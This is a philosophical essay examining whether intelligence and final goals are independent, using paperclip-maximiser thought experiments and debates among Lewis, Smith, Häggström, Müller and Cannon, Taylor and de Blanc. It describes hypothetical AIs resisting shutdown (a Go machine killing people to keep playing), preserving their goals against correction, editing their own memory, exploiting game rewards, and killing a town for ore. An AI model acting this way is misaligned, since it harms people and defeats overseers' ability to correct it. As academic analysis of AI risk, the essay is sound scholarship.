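A paperclip maximiser that took all three steps would work out that people matter more than paperclips, want to protect them, and stop treating them as raw material. Independence would then be false, because good reasoning alone would have changed the machine's goal. But the machine might stop partway. It could know what is good and not care, or care a little and keep making paperclips.

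### Knowing what is good

The first step requires the moral realism that Cuneo defended, on which moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes. It also requires that a good reasoner can discover those facts. The philosopher Leonard Dung reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that about 65% of metaethicists in a large 2020 survey accepted realism or leaned towards it.

Realists who doubt the orthogonality thesis argue that a machine capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, and would surely know that no bachelor is married. It couldn't learn such things by observation alone, so it would need a general ability to work out truths it can't observe. These realists think it would be strange if that ability worked everywhere except in ethics. They grant that one can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, but they say one can also imagine a brilliant scientist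 who denies evolution, and nobody would expect to get one by building the best scientist they could.

The comparison is weakest on how reasoners find their mistakes. Someone who denies evolution has to explain away the fossils, and a false theorem contradicts other theorems, but a false moral view may not conflict with anything. An agent that starts from the principle that only paperclips are good can make all its opinions consistent while keeping that principle. Realists reply that reasoning does more than remove contradictions. Parfit's imaginary man, who doesn't mind future agony if it falls on a Tuesday, never contradicts himself, yet on reflection most people can see that his attitude is absurd. That may be a real insight, but it is unclear whether a machine would need the same kind of insight to be good at planning.

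Dung's short summary of the article cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence for the first step, because the regime dismissed many of those scientists for being Jewish, and objecting to that doesn't require exceptional intelligence.

### Butter in the fridge

Even if the machine discovers what is good, it is unclear why this would affect what it does. Michael Smith (1989) describes the difficulty as a clash between three attractive claims. Moral judgments seem to be beliefs, since they can be true or false. They also seem to motivate people. But beliefs alone don't seem to motivate anyone. Someone who believes that an antibiotic will cure her infection won't take it unless she also wants to get better, or at least thinks she ought to.

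According to the Humean theory of motivation, beliefs can't motivate by themselves, so action always requires a desire as well as a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) suggests that this is still the dominant view. Some moral realists, including Smith, support the theory, so accepting it doesn't mean denying that there are moral facts.

Smith's main argument for it, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), turns Anscombe's distinction between the shopper and the detective into a claim about how mental states behave. Someone who believes that there is butter in the fridge tends to lose that belief on opening the door and seeing none. Someone who wants there to be butter in the fridge goes on wanting it, and may go to the shop. The argument then runs:

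1. Anyone with a reason that moves them to act has a goal.
2. Having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit.
3. Only desires are states of that kind.
4. So nobody acts without a desire.

Opponents attack the third premise by arguing that some states, which philosophers call "besires", are both beliefs and desires, and that moral beliefs may be among them. Smith objects that this is incoherent, because the same state would have to both disappear and persist when the person saw that the world didn't match it. This objection would be decisive if the belief and the desire had the same content. But someone who thinks it right to visit a sick friend has a belief about what is right and a desire to visit. Noticing that she hasn't gone yet gives her no reason to drop either.

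Smith also argues that any supposed besire can be separated into a belief and a desire. This seems to happen in depression, when a person may remain convinced that she ought to visit her friend but lose all inclination to go. *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment* argues similarly that a change in someone's bodily condition can end the desire and leave the belief, so the two must have been separate states. A defender of besires could answer that depression replaces the besire with an ordinary belief that has the same content. This answer is less convincing because it is hard to think of an observation that would refute it.

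*A State of Besire* (2021) offers hope as a better example. Brown hopes for a pay rise. When his boss tells him he won't get one, he stops believing that he will, but he may go on hoping that she'll change her mind. When his next payslip shows no rise, he stops hoping too. So hope survives strong contrary evidence, as a desire would, but ends when the evidence is conclusive, as a belief would. The paper also argues that hope is more than a belief plus a desire. Alex and Vera each have a lottery ticket, want to win and think it unlikely. Alex plans how to spend the money and looks forward to the draw, while Vera refuses to get her hopes up.

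A Humean could say that Alex and Vera differ only in what they let themselves think about. But even if hope is a besire, it is the wrong kind to lead a machine to better goals. Brown gives up hope because he learns that the money isn't coming, but he would still like to have it. A maximiser could hope for paperclips in the same way. *Appetitive besires and the fuss about fit* looks for besires in appetites instead, hypothesising that an appetite is a kind of perception. This would make besires ordinary, but it wouldn't show that a machine without appetites has any.

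If besires exist, Separability fails for the creatures that have them, because the desire could not be removed without removing the belief. Difference would still hold, as it does for Millikan's honeybees.

Many opponents of the Humean theory think a moral belief can produce a separate desire, so they don't rely on besires. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman who thinks it right to keep a promise instead of helping a stranger usually feels moved to keep it. If she changes her mind, her motivation changes too. Her new belief may have produced a new desire, or, on the Humean explanation, she may have wanted all along to do whatever was right. Both explanations fit her equally well, but only the Humean one implies that a machine that has never wanted to do what is right would be unmoved by learning what is right.

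Neil Sinhababu defends an even stronger Humean principle, that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is among its premises. A maximiser's only final desire is for paperclips. If he is right, moral reasoning could affect what it wants only by connecting morality with the supply of paperclips.

### Hiring Meane

In *Desire as belief* (1988), the philosopher David Lewis gives a mathematical objection to the idea that desires are beliefs about what is good. He also imagines that your department must hire one of two candidates, Meane or Neiss. Neiss is an old friend and a pleasant colleague. Meane is neither, but is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis's opponent concludes that a belief has moved you against all your desires. Lewis replies that desires can be warm or cold, and that you acted on a cold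 desire to hire the best candidate.

Lewis then expresses his opponent's view as an equation. Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and let A° (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that it would be good if Meane got it. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational agent's desire for A always equals its credence in A°:

V(A) = C(A°)

Here V stands for desirability and C for credence. For simplicity, Lewis treats goodness as all or nothing.

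Suppose your credence is 1/2 that Meane will get the job and 1/2 that this would be good, and you treat them as independent. Meane's getting the job is worth 1 to you if it is good and 0 if it isn't. Then a completely reliable informant tells you that at least one of these propositions is true.

| | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
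| Meane gets the job, and this isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, and it wouldn't have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Credence that it would be good = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3

Desirability of Meane getting the job = (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 0) = 1/2

Both figures were 1/2 before you heard the news. The news strengthened your belief that Meane getting the job would be good, but not your desire for it. Desirability here is Jeffrey's average over the ways Meane could get the job, and the news ruled out only a case in which Meane doesn't get it.

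Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, sets out the general argument:

1. If the thesis is true of rational agents, it must stay true of them whatever they learn.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. Philosophers call this assumption Invariance.
3. After learning A, the agent's credence in A° is C(A° given A). So by the thesis and Invariance, C(A° given A) must equal C(A°).
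4. Ordinary learning can destroy that equality. After the informant's message, C(A° given A) is still 1/2 but C(A°) is 2/3.

So anyone who accepts the thesis has to reject conditionalisation. Lewis thought it much more reasonable to reject the thesis.

### One formula, many goals

Lewis's opponents have a simple way out, which is to change the equation. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed that the desire for A should match the credence that A would be good *given that A is true*:

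V(A) = C(A° given A)

For Meane, both sides equal 1/2 before and after the news. This also seems closer to what Lewis's opponent should have meant, since someone deciding how much to want an outcome has to suppose that it happens. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) drops the assumption that goodness is all or nothing. He argues that Humeans and their opponents should both accept that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. For example, if Meane's appointment would be equally likely to have a goodness of 10 or 2, its desirability is 6.

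According to Campbell, Lewis answered that Price's equation amounts to a different one:

V(A) = C(G given A)

In one version of the view, G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Lewis called this version "comparatively simple and unproblematic" and did not try to refute it. He said only that it was the wrong form of anti-Humeanism, because it implies that all rational agents ultimately want the same thing. People who expect intelligent machines to converge on good goals would welcome that implication. So the theorem doesn't apply to the version of the view that would most undermine Independence.

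The equation doesn't support that version either. If a machine's only goal is that there be at least a million paperclips, and M is the proposition that there are, then V(A) = C(M given A) for that machine. This has the same form as Lewis's equation, and decision theory doesn't determine whether G or M belongs in the equation. Campbell similarly distinguishes the claim that every rational agent uses the same standard of goodness from the claim that every rational agent uses some standard or other. Only the first claim is incompatible with a rational paperclip maximiser.

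Campbell also thinks that Lewis's theorem begs the question. In the table above, "Meane gets the job" and "it would be good if Meane got the job" are separate propositions, each of which can be true or false whatever the other is. Campbell argues that if desires are beliefs about goodness, a credence in the second is actually the conditional credence that something good happens given that Meane gets the job. The two sides of the equation are then always equal. Lewis had argued elsewhere that no proposition can have a credence that always matches a conditional credence in this way. Campbell replies that this would be a new and disputed argument against the thesis. His defence still makes "it would be good if Meane got the job" a very unusual thing to believe.

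Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that the theorem requires A° to be the same proposition before and after the news. On some theories of ethics, it isn't. If "A is good" means "I approve of A", the sentence expresses a different proposition when a different person says it, and perhaps when the same person's attitudes have changed. Lewis anticipated this reply and wrote that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory", since nothing then makes A° a claim about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit's more interesting example is the view, held by many philosophers, that the right act for a person is the one with the highest expected goodness by that person's own credences. The right treatment for a doctor to prescribe would then depend partly on what she believes about the drugs, even if health is objectively good.

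Neither theory implies that the maximiser would change its goal. If "good" means "I approve of it", the machine is correct to believe that paperclips are good. The theory about right action allows for an objective good, but it doesn't explain why the machine would want to do what is right.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep Lewis's original equation but restrict what it covers. They separate non-evaluative propositions, such as who gets the job, from evaluative ones about what is good. If an agent treats the two sorts as independent, learning a purely non-evaluative fact doesn't change its evaluative credences, so the equation still holds. The informant's message broke the equation because it concerned both sorts of proposition at once. Where facts and values are correlated, Bradley and List reject Invariance instead. If Meane's appointment is evidence about whether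 appointing Meane is good, learning of it should affect how desirable it seems.

This is a neat answer to Lewis, but it doesn't support the view that learning science would improve a machine's goals. The agent that Bradley and List describe could learn every fact about metallurgy and human physiology without changing its opinion about which complete states of the world are good.

Invariance is also inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis was using, as *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) shows. On Jeffrey's scale, anything certain has a desirability of 0, so even the best news drops to 0 once an agent has learned it. Without assuming Invariance, the paper also refutes every version of the thesis that has only two levels of goodness. Versions with more levels can survive if the content of propositions about value can vary.

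Lewis's theorem therefore gives Difference limited support. It shows that a desire isn't the same thing as a credence in a fixed proposition about what is good, but it doesn't rule out that beliefs about goodness cause desires.

### A machine that writes ethics papers

Moral internalism offers a different connection between knowing and caring. In its strong form, it says that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Dung credits Olle Häggström with combining this with realism to reach a striking conclusion:

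1. There are objective moral truths, and it is possible to know them.
2. A superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly more intelligent than humans, would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

In the 2020 survey, about 41% of metaethicists accepted internalism or leaned towards it, and 45% rejected it or leaned against it. The figures don't show how many accepted both internalism and realism, and Dung expects realists to be less sympathetic to internalism than other philosophers are.

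Many internalists hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. But Dung thinks the argument fails even on the strong version of internalism. The usual objection to internalism is the amoralist, a person who fully understands morality but is indifferent to it. Bromwich (2013) mentions psychopaths and depressed people as the standard examples. Strong internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could be completely unmoved by moral considerations, but they deny that such a professor makes sincere moral judgments. On their view, the professor uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory, or lacks the concept.

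Even if strong internalism is true, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge that killing was wrong. As Dung remarks, "This is not comforting." Under internalism, moral judgments always motivate because a judgment that doesn't motivate isn't counted as moral. That makes the second step of the route easier and the first step harder, because a machine needs the right motivation before it can have any moral knowledge.

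A realist could reply that a machine without real moral knowledge wouldn't be fully intelligent. Perhaps it has never felt pleasure or pain, and would see that these matter more than paperclips if it had. Some realists add that a sufficiently curious machine would seek out these experiences. But torturers know what pain feels like and inflict it anyway. And, as Bostrom pointed out, a brilliant planner might lack moral knowledge altogether.

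Peter Railton suggests that a machine might not become highly capable without also becoming moral. Dung reports Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Part of the evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If Railton is right, an AI with high general intelligence might be sensitive to moral considerations by default, and removing that sensitivity might damage its other abilities. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue similarly that humans can ask whether their goals make sense, so a superintelligence should be able to as well.

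Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis concerns goals, not moral abilities. A superintelligence could answer moral questions and examine its own goals better than anyone, and still have no motive to act on its conclusions. This is a good reply to Müller and Cannon, though it leaves open whether a machine would in fact revise its goals. It works less well against Railton if being "responsive" to people's suffering includes being moved by it. In that case his hypothesis is about motivation as well as ability, and only evidence about how minds learn can settle it.

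Dung recognises that such evidence would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to acquire certain abilities. Reinforcement learning suggests otherwise, because engineers can train a system to pursue more or less any reward, including a video-game score. Some systems have become very good at collecting points by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. But Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could produce an agent that handles complex tasks in the real world. Running a company, for example, requires an understanding of other people that an agent doesn't need to win a boat race.

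A capable machine would probably know a great deal about what people consider good, and if moral realism is true, it might also know what is good. Neither kind of knowledge implies that it would care. People tend to treat knowing what is good and caring about it as the same thing. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies, with about 3,900 participants, in which people expected more intelligent AI to be more moral and to have greater moral motivation as well as greater moral competence.

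### Ten paperclips a life

Suppose the machine does care, at least a little. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought objective values, if they existed, would have to be like Plato's Form of the Good, which overrides every contrary inclination in anyone who comes to know it. He concluded that there were no such values. According to the encyclopedia, later philosophers, including realists, have rejected his account of moral motivation. People can grasp a moral fact and fail to act on it because they are weak-willed or have stronger motives. Apparently no contemporary philosopher thinks moral motivation is ordinarily overriding.

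A maximiser's behaviour depends heavily on how strong its moral motive is. Suppose its moral beliefs lead it to value each human life as much as ten paperclips. An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for perhaps four paperclips, so the machine won't kill anyone for their iron. But suppose a town of 10,000 people stands on enough ore for a billion paperclips, and mining it would kill them all. The machine values their lives at only 100,000 paperclips in total, so it would mine the ore.

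Value of sparing the town = 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 paperclips

Value of mining the ore = 1,000,000,000 paperclips

The machine mines the ore. It would spare the town only if it valued each life at more than 100,000 paperclips, and a larger deposit would raise that figure. Any fixed value for a life can be too low if the machine can always find more ore.

This machine has two desires and acts on the stronger. That isn't weakness of will, because a weak-willed person acts against their own overall judgment about what to do, and the machine doesn't. Freedom from weakness of will therefore wouldn't change what it does, although some realists expect that freedom to make a fully rational machine do better than humans. Moral knowledge would save the town only if it gave human lives a weight that no number of paperclips could exceed, or removed the desire for paperclips.

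## Which goals stay stable as an agent learns and reflects

A paperclip maximiser that could edit its own desires would have good reason to keep its desire for paperclips. Yudkowsky usually illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he doesn't want anyone to die and can foresee that he would kill people if he took it. He would be glad to have taken it afterwards, but he has to decide beforehand, based on the goals he has at that point.

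In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) explains that the same reasoning applies to machines. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its current goal will usually win. AI researchers call this tendency goal integrity, and they expect it in agents with almost any final goal.

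The argument covers only changes that an agent chooses knowingly. It doesn't rule out that Gandhi might take the pill thinking it was aspirin, or fight in a war and gradually get used to killing. The argument also requires the agent to have a goal definite enough to judge the change by, and someone wondering what to do with their life may not have one.

### A Go player that questions winning

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a truly intelligent machine would not take its goal for granted. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal, from general intelligence, which is the whole range of human cognitive abilities, including the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. In their view, orthogonality is true of instrumental intelligence, but a machine would need superhuman general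 intelligence to escape human control. They conclude that the usual argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses.

Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide on reflection that it was pointless and stop. Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a superintelligence from doing the same. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, have no inclination to, reflect on them without revising them, or revise them without acting on the revision. They find all four implausible because humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

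Müller and Cannon consider a machine whose only goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing everyone might improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would realise this but not that killing everyone is bad, or that it could question the goal of winning.

Häggström agrees that the machine could consider these thoughts but denies that it would have to accept them. It could also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence would make it less likely to believe it. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", then killing everyone isn't bad when it makes no difference to the number of wins, and an intelligent machine will see that. If "bad" refers to an objective moral fact, the machine might recognise the fact, but whether moral beliefs motivate by themselves is a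 separate question.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only that of making them until it found something worthier.

This answer is consistent, but it makes the stability of final goals partly a matter of definition, since any goal that an agent gives up on reflection turns out not to have been its final goal. It shows that a steadfast maximiser is possible, but not that a machine that has pursued paperclips for years is one. The machine's final goal might always have been to make paperclips unless something worthier came up, and until then it would behave just like a steadfast maximiser. Müller and Cannon's evidence from humans is similarly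 limited, because it shows that a generally intelligent agent can have goals that are open to revision, but not that it must. Häggström suspects that people try out different goals because they don't know what they want, which might be a weakness that a more intelligent agent would lack.

### When changing a goal pays

Even a steadfast paperclip maximiser might change its goal under pressure from others. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The kidnapper can read the maximiser's code, so pretending to obey won't work. The maximiser rewrites its goal because obeying leads to more paperclips.

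*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) deals mainly with less dramatic cases, which involve promises. Suppose Alice can deliver enough wire for 1,000 paperclips, and the maximiser promises to pay her afterwards with something worth 200 paperclips. Once it has the wire, paying her would only reduce the number of paperclips. Alice foresees this and doesn't deliver. If the maximiser visibly changes its goal so that breaking a promise counts as badly as losing 300 paperclips, it will prefer to pay, and Alice can rely on it.

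Paperclips gained without the change = 0

Paperclips gained with the change = 1,000 − 200 = 800

So the machine has reason, under its original goal, to change that goal. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that are likely to hold in most such cases: the machine expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal. A reputation for honesty might work instead, but they argue that reputation is less reliable in a machine that can rewrite itself. If it cheats one person, it can regain others' trust by changing its goal afterwards, so it has less to lose.

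How much a machine changes its goal depends on how powerful it is relative to others. A machine far more powerful than everyone else doesn't need to reassure anyone, so it can keep its goal. One that faces a few powerful rivals will probably make some changes. If many equally powerful machines are fighting to survive, each might give up almost all of its original goal, and they could converge on nearly the same one because it is useful in bargaining. Miller and colleagues count these cases against orthogonality because a more intelligent machine would make different changes from a less intelligent one. They still accept that more or less any goal can persist at any level of intelligence in some environment.

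Independence therefore fails in some environments, because an agent free to keep its goal would choose to change it. The maximiser changes its goal because other agents will treat it better if it wants something else, not because it has discovered anything wrong with wanting paperclips. A machine that cared about people could come under the same pressure to stop. The change also doesn't make the machine more open-minded. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a reformed maximiser uses a lot of computing power to search its own code for any hidden mechanism that would restore its old goal.

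### Preferences that go in a circle

Taylor argues that a different pressure applies to any capable agent, with or without powerful neighbours. Suppose a machine prefers copper paperclips to steel ones, steel to brass, and brass to copper, and will pay a cent to swap any clip for one it prefers. It starts with a copper clip and pays to swap it for brass, then the brass for steel, then the steel for copper. It ends up with a copper clip again, three cents poorer. Anyone who knows its preferences can repeat this until the machine has no money left, so philosophers call such an agent a money pump.

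An intelligent agent would notice inconsistencies in its preferences and revise them. Taylor concludes that the more intelligent an agent is, the more closely its beliefs and preferences tend to match those that decision theory describes. Less intelligent agents can't get very close, because in a complicated world the calculations are too large for them. So intelligence and values are not independent, which is evidence against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Taylor thinks the argument casts some doubt on the weak form too, since very inconsistent preferences limit how intelligent an agent can be.

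The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but consistency doesn't determine what the machine should want. It can break the circle by reversing any one of its three preferences:

| Preference it reverses | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| Copper over steel | Steel, brass, copper |
| Steel over brass | Brass, copper, steel |
| Brass over copper | Copper, steel, brass |

Each repair ranks a different metal first, and consistency gives no reason to prefer one repair over another. This is a good example of what Taylor means by obliqueness, since intelligence changes the machine's values without making them converge with anyone else's. But an agent that simply wants as many paperclips as possible, or as many staples, has no circular preferences to repair.

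It is also hard to tell whether an agent is being inconsistent. A machine that enjoyed swapping clips might be happy to pay three cents for three swaps that left it with its original clip, just as people pay to ride a carousel. Whether the machine is losing money or spending it depends on whether it values the swaps themselves. The pressure to be consistent therefore applies only to agents that would rather keep the three cents than make the swaps.

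### A corridor with a fifth location

An agent's goal may stop being well defined when the agent changes its ontology, the set of objects and properties it uses to describe the world. Scientific progress sometimes causes such a change. For example, a machine might be designed to keep a room at a certain temperature, with its goal defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts a quantum theory that has no clearly defined atoms, its goal may no longer determine which states of the room are good. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of situation an ontological crisis.

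De Blanc proposes translating the goal. The agent works out which states in its old model each state in the new model corresponds to, and then gives the new state the average value of those old states:

New value of a state = sum, over old states, of (probability that it corresponds to that old state) × (value of that old state)

To find the probabilities, de Blanc's program looks for two maps, one from the new model to the old and one back, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions. For example, it translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The two models' predictions of the agent's sensor readings should also match. The program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

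De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. After ten runs from random starting points, the program's best map matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle location almost evenly between the two old middle ones. The last column below shows the same map applied to a different goal, standing at old location 3.

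| New location | Old location it corresponds to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates well, since the agent should still go to the right end. The other goal is harder to translate. Old location 3 was both third from the left and next to the right end. In the longer corridor those are different places, and the map gives more weight to the one next to the right end. That might be what the agent cared about, but nothing in its original goal indicates this.

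De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Defining an agent's goal by its sensory inputs would avoid the problem, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the agent's theories change. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside the machine. A reward signal is only a proxy for what they care about, and the machine might manipulate it.

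Taylor doubts that any satisfactory translation between ontologies exists. Translation would be easy if the new ontology only added detail to the old one, but the two may conflict. For example, someone may believe that a house has a few rooms connected in one way and then learn that it has more rooms connected differently. The old floor plan can't be mapped onto the new one without some distortion, and Taylor thinks the history of physics is like this. One could choose the translation with the least distortion, but this requires a measure of distortion, and Taylor thinks choosing a measure is more like having a preference than following a rule of reason. Taylor also suggests that paperclips are a natural category for agents of roughly human intelligence but a less natural one for more intelligent agents.

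Ontological crises are the most serious challenge to goal stability, because they undermine the argument about Gandhi's pill. Gandhi could reject the pill because he could judge it by his present goal. An agent in an ontological crisis has to choose between translations of its goal, and where the old goal no longer applies, the agent can't use it to judge which translation is better.

Some people reply that real values survive changes of ontology. People didn't stop caring about one another when they learned that humans are made of atoms. A child who looks forward to a cake and finds that nobody baked one still wants cake, so his values haven't changed. If a value seems to vanish, perhaps the person only ever cared about something related to it, such as the sense of purpose that came with a religious belief. But one can explain away any apparent counterexample this way, and some defenders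 of the view are willing to define values as whatever survives. The view is also hard to believe in the case of a robot that cares only about conscious pleasure and becomes convinced that nothing in its universe is conscious. The robot might keep its goal, but it would then rank all possible futures equally and have no reason to do anything.

Some agents might never have an ontological crisis. If an agent's prior and utility function use the same basic vocabulary, the agent will try to explain every new observation in that vocabulary. Its goal will always apply, though the agent may become very confused if the vocabulary isn't rich enough to describe what it sees.

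For most agents, how much learning new physics damages a goal probably depends on the goal. A paperclip maximiser that learns quantum field theory can still recognise a bent piece of wire, so most of its decisions will stay the same. It will have to decide about odd cases, such as a clip one atom thick that could never hold paper. Different maximisers might decide differently, and over a long enough future these decisions could matter a great deal. But every sensible translation of the goal into the new physics still leads to large quantities of something like paperclips, and the change gives a maximiser no particular reason to start caring about people.

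### Agony on a Tuesday

Some goals are clear and consistent but depend on an arbitrary distinction. Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't mind future pain if it falls on a Tuesday. The man would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a slightly painful one on Wednesday, even though he knows the agony will feel just as bad on a Tuesday. If his preference is irrational, a preference for paperclips over everything else might be irrational too.

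On one interpretation, the man is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays, so when Tuesday begins he starts to care about the pain and regrets having scheduled the operation. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the philosopher Sharon Street's point that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. He could also become a money pump, since on Monday he would pay to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and early on Tuesday he would pay to move it back. So part of what seems irrational about him may be inconsistency over time rather than anything about Tuesdays as such.

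A steadier man, who stayed indifferent throughout Tuesday, would be harder to criticise. He would feel the pain but wouldn't want it to stop, and he would have no regrets on Wednesday. Street, who holds that a person's reasons depend on what that person already values, defends eccentrics whose attitudes are fully coherent. Parfit held that the way agony feels gives everyone a reason to avoid it, and that it feels the same on any day of the week. But pain may be bad largely because people mind it. If the steadier man doesn't mind it, it isn't obvious that he is overlooking anything.

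An agent can have excellent reasons to avoid arbitrary distinctions in its beliefs without having any reason to avoid them in its goals. Good reasoners, for example, give very little credence to the hypothesis that emeralds are grue, meaning green if first observed before some future date and blue otherwise. Someone who believes this hypothesis will be surprised when emeralds first observed after that date are green. But a person with a stable, arbitrary preference about Tuesdays will never be surprised in this way, because the preference doesn't predict anything.

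Taylor gives a more empirical argument. People who think hard about their values tend to notice symmetries between the things they care about, and then adjust their values to match. For example, Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if you ought to rescue a child drowning in front of you, you also ought to help a child starving far away, because distance by itself makes no moral difference. Some of Singer's readers have changed what they do with their money. Taylor thinks this is hard to describe as learning new facts while keeping the same values, and expects a superintelligence to notice many more symmetries than people have.

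Singer's readers may instead have discovered what they already cared about. If someone wanted to prevent suffering but had never thought about distant children, the argument corrected an oversight. This explanation is less convincing for readers who had wanted to put their neighbours first and were argued out of it, so those readers are better evidence for Taylor. But people who spend years thinking about such questions may have liked general principles to begin with, so their opinions are weak evidence about how reflection would affect other people.

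Even if reflection favours symmetry, it is unlikely to change a paperclip maximiser's goal. The maximiser values every paperclip equally, regardless of where it is, when it exists or who owns it, which makes its goal more symmetrical than most people's. It does treat paperclips differently from staples, and a machine that disliked arbitrary distinctions for their own sake might start making both. But that dislike would be a second goal, and a machine without it would keep valuing only paperclips, because valuing staples too would lead to fewer paperclips.

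Symmetry could also matter in a more practical way. An agent might learn a general habit of looking for simple principles because it is useful in science, then apply that habit to its goals without deciding to. The argument about Gandhi's pill doesn't rule this out, since it covers only deliberate changes. Whether such habits spread from beliefs to goals depends on how the particular agent learns, and no norm of reasoning requires them to.

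### Goals that need a mistake

The most direct conflict between epistemic norms and goals arises when a goal depends on getting something wrong. This can happen in two ways.

A goal may rest on a false belief. Suppose a machine builds temples because it thinks a god wants them, then becomes convinced that the god doesn't exist. If it wanted the temples only as a means to something else, such as a good harvest, it will stop building them. If pleasing the god was its final goal, the evidence won't remove that goal but may leave the machine no way to pursue it. A goal can also allow for such discoveries in advance. Miller and colleagues describe a machine that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the machine learns the answer, it will pursue something different, but it doesn't need to change its goal.

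Some goals require an agent to be ignorant or mistaken, like that of Bostrom's AI that wants to be stupid, or of the man who aims to always believe the worst of an acquaintance. Such a goal and good reasoning can't both last, but the goal won't necessarily be what changes. By the logic of Gandhi's pill, the agent would sacrifice good reasoning first to protect its goal. The man should avoid evidence, and a machine with the same aim might edit its own memory.

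So the combination is unstable, and Independence fails for such goals. The more ignorance the goal requires, the more accuracy the agent loses. Kelly's film-goer can leave the room and remain well informed about everything else, but a machine that wanted to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 would have trouble with almost any calculation.

### The arborist and the baker

In each of these cases, reflection could remove a goal or change what it means. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that under certain conditions an agent should expect to gain by thinking about its values. The result resembles Good's theorem about free information.

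In one example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange. Each sees two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it, and neither looks better. They then think about why they want it. The arborist wants the seeds, to grow more of the trees, and the baker wants the rind, to flavour pastries. They realise that "divide the orange" covers several different acts, and that one of them, giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker, gives each person what they care about most.

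London and Mohseni use "refinement" to mean splitting an act the agent has already evaluated into more specific versions. Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 5. She expects to find on reflection that one way of dividing it is worth 8 and the other 2, but she doesn't yet know which is which.

Expected value if she doesn't choose how to divide it = (1/2 × 8) + (1/2 × 2) = 5

Expected value if she reflects and chooses the better way = 8

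The general proof has three steps:

1. The agent's present valuation of an act equals what it expects its valuation to be after reflection. London and Mohseni call this assumption the Refinement Reflection Principle. So the present valuation is an expected average over the more specific versions.
2. After reflecting, the agent can choose the best version instead of accepting the average. The best is at least as good as the average, and strictly better unless all the versions are equally good.
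3. The agent is uncertain enough about the result that it gives zero probability to an exact tie. So the expected value of reflecting is strictly higher.

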